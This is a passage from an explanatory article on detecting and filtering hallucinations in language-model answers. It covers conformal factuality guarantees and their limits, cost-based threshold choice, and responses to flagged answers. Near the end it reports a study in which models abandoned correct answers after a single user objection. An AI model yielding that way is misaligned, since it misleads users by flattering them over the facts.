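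This works if the calibration questions and the new ones are *exchangeable*, roughly as if they had all been drawn at random from the same pool. The guarantee is an average over such questions, so answers about little-known people could be wrong more than 10% of the time if answers about famous people are wrong less often.

Facts can also change after a filter is calibrated. In a filter calibrated in June 2026, the calibration questions would have counted "Keir Starmer is prime minister" as true. By September the claim was false, but a filter that checked it against an out-of-date reference would still give it a high score.

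Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on models that answer from supplied reference texts, using biographies, mathematics problems and real search queries. The guarantee did not hold when the new questions differed from the calibration questions or when the researchers added distractors. This limitation is serious because users' questions change all the time, and a developer may not notice until errors appear.

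The other problem is that an empty answer usually counts as factual because it contains no false claims, so a filter could reach 100% factuality by deleting everything. Chen and colleagues found that, at high levels of factuality, many answers were empty or useless. They propose reporting how many answers keep at least one claim, and measuring factuality only among those. If 40 of 100 filtered answers are empty and 10 of the other 60 contain an error, factuality is 90% by the usual measure but 83% among the answers that aren't empty. They also check whether the remaining text contains enough correct information to answer the question.

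A filter also can't add a missing fact or correct a wrong one. Giving the model a good source before it answers can help more. With the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote about little-known people roughly as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did. The experiments supplied the right page, which real search systems can't always find.

Small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as language models asked for a confidence score, and they used less than a hundredth of the computation.

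| | Multiple testing | Conformal filtering |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Flags on sound answers | Answers that still contain a false claim |
| Calibration data | Questions answered correctly | Answers with every claim marked true or false |
| What it leaves open | How many errors it misses | How much useful content it deletes |

### Choosing a threshold by cost

Even with a guarantee, someone must still choose the error level, based on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a stricter setting of the example detector catches only 50% of the fabrications but wrongly flags only 2% of the sound answers. The table compares both settings on 1,000 answers, 50 of them fabrications, and counts each false alarm as one unit of harm.

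| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications missed | 10 | 25 |
| False alarms | 95 | 19 |
| Total cost if a missed fabrication costs 2 | 115 | 69 |
| Total cost if a missed fabrication costs 10 | 195 | 269 |

The lenient setting is better if a missed fabrication does more harm than about five false alarms. For a pub quiz, the strict setting is probably right. For drug doses, a missed error could easily be a thousand times worse than a few minutes of checking. The choice also depends on the base rate. With 400 fabrications, the lenient setting is better even when a miss is less than half as bad as a false alarm.

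If a missed error does $c$ times as much harm as a false alarm, acting on a flag is worthwhile when the probability that the answer is bad exceeds $1/(1+c)$. The reader then makes the same trade-off that a model would make under the exam penalty Kalai and colleagues propose for wrong answers.

The rule also shows when a detector is not worth using. At a base rate of 5% and the lenient setting, checking the flagged answers is worthwhile only if $c$ is above 2.4. If $c$ is above about 86, the unflagged answers are worth checking as well, since 10 of those 865 are fabricated. Someone verifying drug doses should therefore check all of them, and could use a detector only to choose which to check first.

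### Abstain, warn, check or regenerate

The simplest response is to withhold every flagged answer. In the example with 50 fabrications, this stops 40 of them but also withholds 95 sound answers, a tenth of all the sound ones. With 400 fabrications, it stops 320 and withholds only 60 sound answers. Abstention therefore suits a system whose flags are usually right, or a task where a wrong answer does serious harm. Conformal filtering is milder because it can withhold one claim and keep the rest of the answer.

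A warning keeps good answers available, but when bad answers are rare, most warnings are wrong and readers may learn to ignore them. Readers may also assume that answers without a warning have been verified. They can't easily spot the errors from an answer's presentation, since Forum AI reported that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden errors. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a warning icon did not reduce trust, but clicking a button to check the answer did.

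Checking the flagged answers is usually the best response when most flags are false alarms, because the detector has already reduced the number to check from 1,000 to 135. Suppose the second check compares each flagged answer with a reliable record, catches 90% of the fabrications that reach it and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound answers. It will reject 36 fabrications and about 5 sound answers, so 88% of its rejections are right. This result depends on the two methods making different mistakes, so a second measure of uncertainty would add much less.

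Regenerating a flagged answer may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose this happens to 5% of the sound answers that the detector flags, or about 5 of the 95. At the rates Kim and colleagues measured for uncertainty-based methods, regeneration would fix about 12 of the 40 fabrications if all 40 were recoverable errors. If all were persistent, it would fix fewer than two and leave more wrong answers than before. Regenerating makes more sense when the model is given new information, such as a source or the exact constraint that the answer broke.

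The request should not simply tell the model that it was wrong. In the climate study, people challenged 15 models that had correctly assessed common misconceptions, and after several rounds of argument the accuracy of all 15 had fallen by 30% to 35%. When a model changed its answer, it usually did so after the first objection, which could be as simple as "I don't think that's right". However, according to UA.News, the Brennan Center for Justice found that leading chatbots kept rejecting well-known conspiracy theories about vote rigging even when users insisted. Still, at a base rate of 5%, 70% of the example detector's flags are false alarms, and an automatic message announcing an error would challenge 95 correct answers.
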